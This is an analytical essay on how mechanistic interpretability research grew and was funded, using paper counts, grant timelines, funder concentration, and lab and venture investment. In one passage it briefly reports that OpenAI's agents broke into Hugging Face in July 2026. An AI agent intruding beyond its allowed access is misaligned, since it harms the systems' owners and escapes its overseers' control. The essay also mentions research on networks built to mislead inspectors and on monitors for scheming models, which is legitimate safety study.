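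| 2026 | – | – | 801 |

The preprint figures come from *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which searched titles and abstracts on arXiv, the main site for computer science preprints, for mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing. An earlier search included the word "interpretability" alone, which brought in almost all of general machine learning. The narrower search is better, but it still catches probing papers whose authors would not call their work mechanistic.

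The conference figures come from *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), which used software to extract keywords from 80,814 papers accepted at five large AI conferences. The third column counts all submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, accepted or not. The workshop has run three times, at ICML in 2024, NeurIPS in 2025 and ICML in 2026. The 2025 edition attracted more than 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno).

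All three counts show fast growth, but estimates of the field's size depend heavily on the source. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found only 23 publications for 2024, less than a tenth of that year's preprint count. They note that much of the research appears on blogs and forums, which such databases do not cover, and that some researchers do similar work without using the term.

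Changes in vocabulary can also make a field seem to grow. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that researchers were using probes long before anyone called them mechanistic. Many researchers now classify probing as a mechanistic method. A professor who adopts the new label adds to the count of researchers in the field without changing her research. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, describes a similar change in the wider field, where researchers had only recently settled on common keywords.

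The rise also partly reflects the growth of AI research in general. The five conferences accepted 12,121 papers in 2023 and 19,800 in 2025. Mechanistic interpretability's share of those papers grew nearly fivefold, from 0.11% to 0.51%, while its number of papers grew almost eightfold.

The latest workshop figure should be discounted more heavily. *An Analysis of AI Generated Content*, by the workshop's programme chairs (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026), found that AI-written text had become much more common among submissions. Single-author papers, which tended to contain more of it, rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. Without them, submissions grew by a factor of about 4.7 over those two years rather than 5.6. This adjustment excludes some genuine work and misses some AI-written papers with several authors, but it suggests that most of the increase is real.

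Staff numbers seem to have grown much more slowly than preprints. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fits a growth rate of 21% a year for technical AI safety staff, and interpretability is one of its three largest categories. At that rate, staff would have increased by 77% between 2022 and 2025, while preprints increased eightfold. If interpretability staff grew at about that rate, most of the extra papers must have come from people outside the AI safety organisations or from people writing more papers each.

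### How the starting date changes the answer

The usual starting point for measuring the funding lag is March 2020, when the circuits essay *Zoom In* was published. DARPA's programme, which began in May 2017, gives an earlier one.

| Event | Date | Months after *Zoom In* | Months after DARPA's start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's Explainable AI programme begins | May 2017 | −34 | 0 |
| *Zoom In* | March 2020 | 0 | 34 |
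| Open Philanthropy's first call | October 2021 | 19 | 53 |
| Awards under that call | April 2022 | 25 | 59 |
| NDIF announced | May 2024 | 50 | 84 |
| Open Philanthropy's broader call | February 2025 | 59 | 93 |

If the field began with *Zoom In*, outside money came late. The first awards came two years after that paper, and a public facility came more than four years after it. Money came early if the field began in 2017, because a government agency was funding research on explaining neural networks almost three years before *Zoom In*, and some of that work already looked inside the networks.

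It would be equally reasonable to date the field's start even earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces modern efforts to understand networks' internals to the first practical successes of deep learning. It describes a 2014 study by Zeiler and Fergus that visualised what the image network AlexNet had learned, with edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. Researchers then found individual neurons in language networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Counting from 2014, the conclusion is again that DARPA's money arrived late, by about three years.

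No starting date is neutral, because each depends on what counts as the same field. *Zoom In* is the better starting point for studying the foundation grants, since Open Philanthropy modeled its 2021 call for proposals on the circuits research, but it can't show whether outside money preceded mechanistic work, because it excludes DARPA by definition.

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in general support in March 2017, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. OpenAI researchers published *Zoom In* three years later. The grant does not count as outside funding because it went to a frontier lab, and there is no way to tell how much of it, if any, paid for interpretability. But the foundation had helped pay for the lab that produced the early circuits research, so it is hard to say that the research happened entirely without philanthropy.

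### If money came first

If grants caused the growth, it should speed up after the awards, once recipients have had time to hire people and do the work. The date of a typical conference paper would be

t(paper) = t(award) + h + r + v

where h is the time to hire, r the time to do the research and v the time for peer review. A preprint skips v. Suppose a professor receives an award in April 2022, takes on a doctoral student that September and finishes a project with him a year later. The preprint appears in autumn 2023 and the conference paper some time in 2024. An independent researcher who is already working on the problem can publish much sooner, as Arthur Conmy did on his Long-Term Future Fund grant.

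The preprint counts fit this timetable quite well. They rose by 17% in 2022, 54% in 2023, 106% in 2024 and 156% in 2025. Conference papers roughly doubled in 2024 and almost quadrupled in 2025.

The growth before 2022 fits less well, because preprints doubled between 2020 and 2021, before any of the named grants. Redwood received general support in 2021 but began its interpretability work only around December of that year.

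The grants were also small compared with the growth. If a paper takes one researcher half a year, and a researcher costs $150,000 a year including overheads, the estimated $19.4 million would pay for about 260 papers. The grants could therefore account directly for at most 23% of the 1,120 preprints that researchers posted between 2022 and 2025, or 12% if papers cost twice as much. These figures are illustrative, but actual costs would have to be implausibly low for the recorded grants to have paid for most of the research. Grants can also cause growth indirectly, by paying for software or training that other people use, which paper counts cannot measure.

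Other topics grew as fast or faster with less help from grants. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Preprints on RLHF and closely related methods grew 71-fold, from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, while interpretability preprints grew about 9.5-fold. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists no grants for RLHF or those related methods, but companies needed RLHF for their products, which gave researchers plenty of reason to study it.

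Interpretability grew no faster than AI safety as a whole. A separate search in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, designed to count each safety preprint only once, found 351 in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025, almost an 11-fold increase. If the 2022 awards had especially boosted interpretability, it should have grown faster than other safety topics. The comparison is imperfect because those topics also received grants, and interpretability papers may not mention safety.

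DARPA's programme better fits the view that the money came first. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found two publications on "explainable artificial intelligence" for 2017, the year the programme started, and 22 for 2018, followed by rapid growth. But DARPA had put that phrase in the programme's title, so its teams had good reason to use it in their papers. Publications on "interpretable" AI or machine learning also began to grow faster after 2018, which suggests a broader cause than DARPA's wording.

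### If growth came first

Funders may instead have noticed a growing field and decided to support it. In that case, funding should rise after the number of papers does, and keep rising as the field grows.

Several of the later programmes came after the field had already grown. The Trump administration recommended an interpretability programme in July 2025, after preprints in the field had more than tripled between 2022 and 2024. DARPA consulted universities about the programme in 2026, the same year Schmidt Sciences opened its pilot. By then researchers were filling a workshop at a major conference, and a funder could expect plenty of good applications.

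The 2021 call is harder to explain this way. Funders decide well before they announce awards, so the relevant date is August 2021 at the latest, when Open Philanthropy published a draft of the call. Researchers had posted 34 preprints in 2020 and perhaps 40 in the first seven months of 2021, so there was not much growth to respond to. Open Philanthropy was acting on a promising line of results from a few people, one of whom wrote the interpretability part of the call.

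The recorded amounts do not follow the field's growth either. The estimate for interpretability alone peaks at $8.3 million in 2022, when the preprint count was 81, and falls to $0.8 million in 2025, when the count was 657. If the money from Open Philanthropy's 2025 call were divided equally among its research areas, work on model internals would receive about $11 million. That would raise the 2025 estimate to nearly $12 million, close to the 2024 figure with NDIF included and well above the 2022 figure. The list of awards from that call is unpublished, and including it could change whether funding appears to have grown with the field or fallen.

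### If both followed the labs and better language models

It is also possible that neither the funding nor the field's growth caused the other, and that funders and researchers both responded after frontier labs published striking results and released impressive language models. If so, funding and paper counts should both rise after the same events, though foundations and students may react at different speeds. Funders should also mention the labs or their models when they explain their decisions.

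Funders often cited earlier developments in AI when explaining what they wanted to fund. In his 2021 requirements, Olah asked for work like the circuits research he and his colleagues had done at OpenAI. When NSF announced NDIF in 2024, NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, began by saying, "Chatbots have transformed society's relationship with AI", then added that nobody fully understood how they worked. These statements are better evidence of the funders' motives than the order of the dates, though officials also choose reasons that will appeal to the public.

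Language models clearly affected the number of papers. Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 conference papers a year with a language-model keyword through 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. They argue that as models become larger and more important, the pressure to understand them increases. Mechanistic interpretability grew almost eightfold between 2023 and 2025, faster than the fourfold growth in its main subject, language models.

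The labs' tools may account for some of the difference. Barez and colleagues credit sparse autoencoders with making it possible, by mid-2024, to extract features from models with billions of parameters. Anthropic published its best-known work of this kind in May 2024. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, an open collection of sparse autoencoders, in July, so outside researchers could study features without paying to train their own autoencoders. The number of conference papers rose from 27 to 100 the next year.

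Interest in understanding language models predates ChatGPT, and the circuits researchers were not its only source. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) counted 90 papers on interpretability and analysis at two leading language-processing conferences in 2020 and 160 in 2023, faster growth than in any other subject area the conferences had kept since 2020. Much of that research belonged to an academic tradition of probing, which a lab-centred history can easily miss. Barez and colleagues describe that tradition as flourishing between 2016 and 2019.

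Rapid growth is also common in AI research. Khanbayov and Kurban identify many topics that stayed small for years and then surged within one to three years. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of papers on mechanistic interpretability increased 3.7-fold, compared with 3.8-fold for state space models (an alternative to the transformer design) and 4.6-fold for reasoning. Interpretability's growth therefore needs no special explanation, such as a foundation's call for proposals, though these figures don't show why any of the topics grew.

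This reading is the best fit for 2020 to 2022. The first circuits work came from a lab, preprints doubled the next year, and Open Philanthropy then asked one of the leading researchers what to fund. The reading also holds if the starting date changes, because DARPA's programme also began after deep learning had become useful. But it is very hard to refute. An important lab result or a new model nearly always appears in the year before a rise in funding, so almost any funding series would seem to agree with it.

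The data after 2022 cannot separate the effects of the grants from those of ChatGPT. Because papers appear some time after an award, the main effects of the April 2022 grants should fall in late 2023 and 2024. Research prompted by ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, would be expected in the same period. Yearly totals are too coarse to distinguish the two, and the conference and workshop counts both begin after the awards.

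Open Philanthropy could run a much better test because it knows who applied in 2021 and was turned down. It could compare applicants who narrowly missed a grant with those who narrowly received one and count how many in each group were still publishing on interpretability three years later. If the two groups did about equally well, the money probably changed little. The groups would be small, but even a rough result would be better evidence of cause and effect than the yearly totals.

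### Lab teams and venture investors

Frontier labs do not publish what they spend on interpretability, but we can estimate how large a lab team would cost as much as the outside grants. Those grants total an estimated $19.4 million from 2021 to 2025, an average of $3.9 million a year. Assuming a lab researcher costs $500,000 a year in pay and computing, which may be low, a team of about eight would cost the same. NDIF adds $2.25 million a year while its award lasts, enough for four or five more people.

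Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have interpretability teams. Together they very probably spend several times as much on interpretability as outside funders do, though nobody outside the labs can say how many times as much.

Venture investment is easier to compare because companies announce it. Goodfire raised $50 million in its Series A, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, and later announced a $150 million Series B. Together, the $200 million is about ten times the estimate for outside grants, seven times the narrow total and nearly four times the wide one. Some of it will pay for sales staff and product development, but even if only a third went to research, that would be about $67 million, more than three times the estimated grants.

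Goodfire's funding is a much better guide to venture investment in interpretability than the larger sums sometimes quoted for AI safety start-ups. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts about $268 million from five rounds, excluding Goodfire's Series B. Less than a fifth of that is Goodfire's $50 million, and most of the rest went to companies that protect AI systems from attack.

The order of events is clearer for venture capital than for grants. Goodfire started in 2024, four years after *Zoom In* and two years after the first awards under Open Philanthropy's call. By then the field already had methods, trained researchers and a growing literature, so Goodfire's investors cannot have caused the field's early growth. They and the labs may be responsible for some of the papers since then. If money did lead the growth of interpretability after 2022, most of it probably came from companies and their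 investors.

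## What the grants changed, and the risk of relying on few funders

Yearly totals cannot show what would have happened to a particular project without its grant. Better evidence would come from projects that stopped when a funder turned them down, frank accounts from grantees or funders, or work that no frontier lab had a reason to do. Interpretability research has a little of each.

### Would the work have happened anyway?

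Funders rarely name the applicants they reject, so the closest example of a refused project is Apollo Research's attempt to expand. Apollo wanted a large funder in late 2024 and probably did not find one. Lee Sharkey now continues part of its interpretability work at Goodfire, a company with investors. The lack of a grant may have moved that research to Goodfire instead of ending it, though Sharkey may have had other reasons for leaving Apollo.

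In 2025, regrantors gave the software library TransformerLens $18,000. Manifund described this as bridge funding, which normally means money to keep a project going until it finds a longer-term source. Neel Nanda, who created the library, gave $13,000 of the $18,000. The request suggests that maintenance was at risk without this very small sum, though the code is public and volunteers might have kept it working.

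Grantees have a reason to say that a grant was essential, so a project's start date is better evidence of whether it needed the grant than its acknowledgements are. David Bau's study of how a language model stores facts and Arthur Conmy's work on negative name movers both began before their grants arrived, so both would probably have continued in some form without them, though perhaps more slowly.

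Redwood Research depended much more on grants. Without Open Philanthropy's $9.42 million in 2021, it might not have found the circuit in GPT-2 small, though a university or lab could have employed the same people. This is probably the clearest case of philanthropy changing what interpretability research got done.

General support can also pay for work nobody planned. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. Stan links that work to a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood had given up mechanistic interpretability in 2023, so the example is better evidence for the value of keeping an independent organisation running than for the value of interpretability research.

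Funders have written little about how their grants turned out. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers described what Conmy and Jessica Rumbelow did soon after their grants, but early results cannot show what either would have done without the money. Open Philanthropy should have progress reports from the grantees in its 2021 call, so it probably knows which projects failed. Publishing a summary of those failures would be more useful than publishing another list of grants.

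NSF's shared facility, NDIF, is the best example of work that labs had no reason to do. Anthropic built a similar system for its own staff but had little to gain from running one for outside researchers who wanted to study Meta's models. Eugene Belilovsky's research on networks altered to mislead inspectors is another example because developers would find the subject awkward to pursue. Public sparse autoencoders are a weaker example because Google DeepMind released a large collection of them for free.

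### Where the people went

Nanda went from independent research on an Open Philanthropy grant to Google DeepMind, and Sharkey went from Apollo to Goodfire. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill left Redwood and later worked at Apollo. Jake Mendel left Apollo and became a programme officer at Coefficient Giving. Only Nanda moved to a frontier lab, but these four are a poor sample because they are so few and their careers are easy to follow.

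Independent research can lose out when a grant-funded researcher moves to a frontier lab. A foundation pays for the risky early years, and then the lab gets an experienced researcher and decides what they work on and can publish. Universities and nonprofits also lose someone who could have supervised the next group of students.

The same move can be a success if the grant was meant to train people. A lab researcher can study models that outsiders cannot, use more computing power than most foundations would pay for, and may influence how the lab builds its next model. Nanda also still supports the independent field by giving money to outside projects.

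Which reading is right depends partly on whom the lab would otherwise have hired. If it has ten interpretability posts and will fill them regardless, training another good candidate slightly improves the team and leaves one more person available for independent work. If the lab instead hires every qualified person it can find, each new researcher adds to the total amount of research, but few stay outside the lab. A foundation that wants independent research would then have to pay people to stay independent, which six-month training grants will not do.

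Labs now pay for some of the training. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) reports that Anthropic's fellows programme gives money, mentoring and computing to independent researchers working on subjects including interpretability, who usually produce public research. This leaves foundations with less reason to fund beginners. However, Anthropic runs the programme and gets to observe potential employees over a long period.

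Whole organisations have moved closer to the labs too. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models from inside the company, access that no foundation could have bought. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists unfinished models, source code and training data among what the groups may receive, depending on the assessment.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the conditions on OpenAI's work with outside groups. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will use interpretability to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some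 findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

A university group studying an open model has worse access but does not need to negotiate what it can publish, and this freedom is one of the main things a grant can still provide.

### How concentrated the funding is

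A 2026 digest of AI safety funders lists roughly $554 million in giving for 2025, of which about $400 million, or 72%, came from Coefficient Giving. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice because funders give through one another. The list also covers all of AI safety, not just interpretability.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share, sᵢ, and adding up the results:

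H = Σ sᵢ²

H is 1 if a single funder provides everything and 1/n if n funders provide equal amounts. Eight funders gave money in 2025, but H for the 2025 list is about 0.54, so funding was as concentrated as if it had come from 1.9 equal funders.

Interpretability funding looks even more concentrated. Open Philanthropy provided about 97% of the estimated $19.4 million in outside grants since 2021, though its true share is probably lower because its grants are easier to find than other funders'. Government money changes that share more than any other foundation's grants do. Including NDIF's $9 million lowers it to about two thirds, and adding a generous estimate of $17.5 million for DARPA's Explainable AI programme, much of which came before 2021, lowers it to about 41%.

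There are also fewer independent sources of money than there are funders. Open Philanthropy provided the $12 million behind FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* programme, and Dustin Moskovitz helps fund both Coefficient Giving and Lightcone Commons. If Coefficient rejects an applicant, the next funder they approach may also depend on Moskovitz's money.

That fortune was linked to a frontier lab because Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. That same year, Chris Olah, an Anthropic employee, wrote the interpretability part of Open Philanthropy's call. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved the stake, which it valued at about $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Investing in one funding round falls far short of controlling a company, and there is no public sign that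 the stake affected an interpretability grant. But someone planning to criticise Anthropic's research had a reason to care that the main donor had invested in the company.

### What can go wrong with one large funder

When one funder dominates a field, good research can go unfunded because the funder's staff don't know enough to judge it. In 2025, for example, Open Philanthropy thought it might not recognise a good proposal for a more transparent language model, and someone with such a proposal had few other places to seek funding.

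Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, shows what can happen to an organisation that is out of favour with funders, though it does not do interpretability research. Thomas Larsen, one of the Manifund regrantors who supported it, wrote that it "can't get funded from many of the usual places". Four regrantors gave it $135,000, which is useful but small compared with the grants a large foundation can make.

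The other danger is a sudden change of priorities. If every funder has a 10% chance of leaving the field in a given year, the expected loss is 10% of the money however many funders there are. But if one funder provides 72%, there is a 10% chance of losing most of the field's money at once. With ten equal funders who decide independently, the chance of losing half or more is about one in 600. The real chance would be higher, because funders share advisers and read the same arguments, so their decisions are not independent.

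Relying on few funders also has advantages, because one expert funder can act quickly and back an odd idea that a committee would turn down. A government agency would struggle to match Coefficient Giving's 12-day approval of a $10 million grant, and Open Philanthropy funded Bau again before seeing most of his results. The field could easily have produced less with ten cautious funders.

Quick funding decisions matter most when a project is starting. Relying on few funders does more harm at renewal, when a group has staff to pay and nobody else to ask. A dominant funder could reduce that harm by promising a final year of support whenever it leaves an area. It would give up some flexibility but could still make grants just as quickly.

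### Does interpretability still need philanthropy?

Labs and venture investors very probably put far more into interpretability than outside funders do, so a donor could reasonably conclude that the field no longer needs her money.

Buck Shlegeris comes closest to that view among people who have run a grant-funded interpretability team, since he now thinks Redwood should not have done interpretability research. Nanda's largest recent gift as a regrantor also fits that view, since it went to a different field. But neither man has said that philanthropists should abandon interpretability. Shlegeris still thinks it is worth doing for other reasons, and Nanda may expect someone else to pay for it.

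In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts rejects as unfair the broader complaint that the field has produced few improvements in AI, and argues that there are already many clear cases. He also objects to sceptics who define "interpretability" to exclude the improvement step, because a narrow definition can affect funding. Potts has an interest in the answer, as the professor in charge of an Open Philanthropy grant. His argument supports funding the field, but it also suggests that donors may be less needed, because companies have a reason to pay for interpretability if it improves products.

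A stronger argument for philanthropy is that it can fund work companies are unlikely to do. Wojciech Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation accepts that companies invest heavily in making models safe, but in *Resilience in the age of AI* he calls for independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely, and research that benefits the whole field. Apollo made a more specific argument in 2024, when it offered to test and criticise the field's methods independently of the labs.

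OpenAI describes a similar division of labour, in which labs do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing while independent groups explore new directions. When it gave $7.5 million to the UK's Alignment Project, it argued for supporting research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working on more capable systems. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* also reports that OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects the fund chose. OpenAI has some interest in making these statements, but it is still conceding that its own research plans leave gaps.

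Industry money for outside researchers does not necessarily fill those gaps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that frontier labs set up, runs an AI Safety Fund that gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients. Apollo was one of them, but the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes its project as building black-box monitors for scheming.

It is also unclear how much labs expect to earn from interpretability. If they support it mainly out of concern for safety, or because it trains engineers who can later work on products, a change of leadership could shrink a team quickly. Grants to outside researchers would then give the field some protection against such cuts. The case for grants is much stronger for shared facilities, criticism of labs' methods and research that may take a decade than for another small improvement to sparse autoencoders, which labs and start-ups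 already have good reason to make.

### Whether the new money has arrived

The funder digest projects a steep rise in AI safety giving in 2026, with $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Leaving aside two small funds, Coefficient's share would fall from 72% to about 56%, or to about 65% without the OpenAI Foundation. Much of the apparent gain in funder diversity therefore comes from the OpenAI Foundation, and outside researchers might need to be independent of it.

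The OpenAI Foundation gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024, including $950,000 to Berkeley for research on aligning very capable AI and $1 million to an AI safety fund, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Zaremba has since reported that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants. That programme covers four areas: model safety, biological threats, cybersecurity and young people's use of AI. An equal split would give model safety about $32 million, more than the estimated total of outside interpretability grants since 2021, but interpretability would be only one subject within that area.

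Interpretability research is eligible for the programme's grants. In *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, its advertisement for the programme's first specialist grantmaker, the OpenAI Foundation includes research on how to interpret models in the post's remit and asks candidates to know the subject. The Foundation was still advertising the post in August 2026. Paul Christiano, who commented on the 2021 call, joined the Foundation's board in September. By the start of October, the Foundation had not announced any interpretability grants.

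Anthropic's stock market listing could produce far larger sums. The company reached a $1.5 trillion valuation and plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that price, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. One thousandth of the fund would be nearly four times the estimated total of outside grants to interpretability so far.

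If Anthropic controls the fund, the fund's grants will be lab money. The co-founders' personal gifts would normally count as outside money, but that label is harder to justify when the donors help run the lab. A professor who receives such a gift may choose not to criticise Anthropic, even if free to do so.

Little of this money could have reached researchers yet, because many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Kumar Garg, president of the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, told WFTV that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard", and donors will still have to choose between interpretability and other causes, from malaria to animal welfare. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX is a recent reason not to hire staff before expected gifts arrive. *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026)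 describes the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most cost-effective ways to do good, as still recovering from that collapse.

If any of 2026's new money reached interpretability research, it most likely came through the UK's Alignment Project. Granted AI, a website for grant seekers, lists interpretability among the subjects of the project's first round. About £27 million shared among roughly 60 projects would average around £450,000 each, enough to employ a small team for a year or two.
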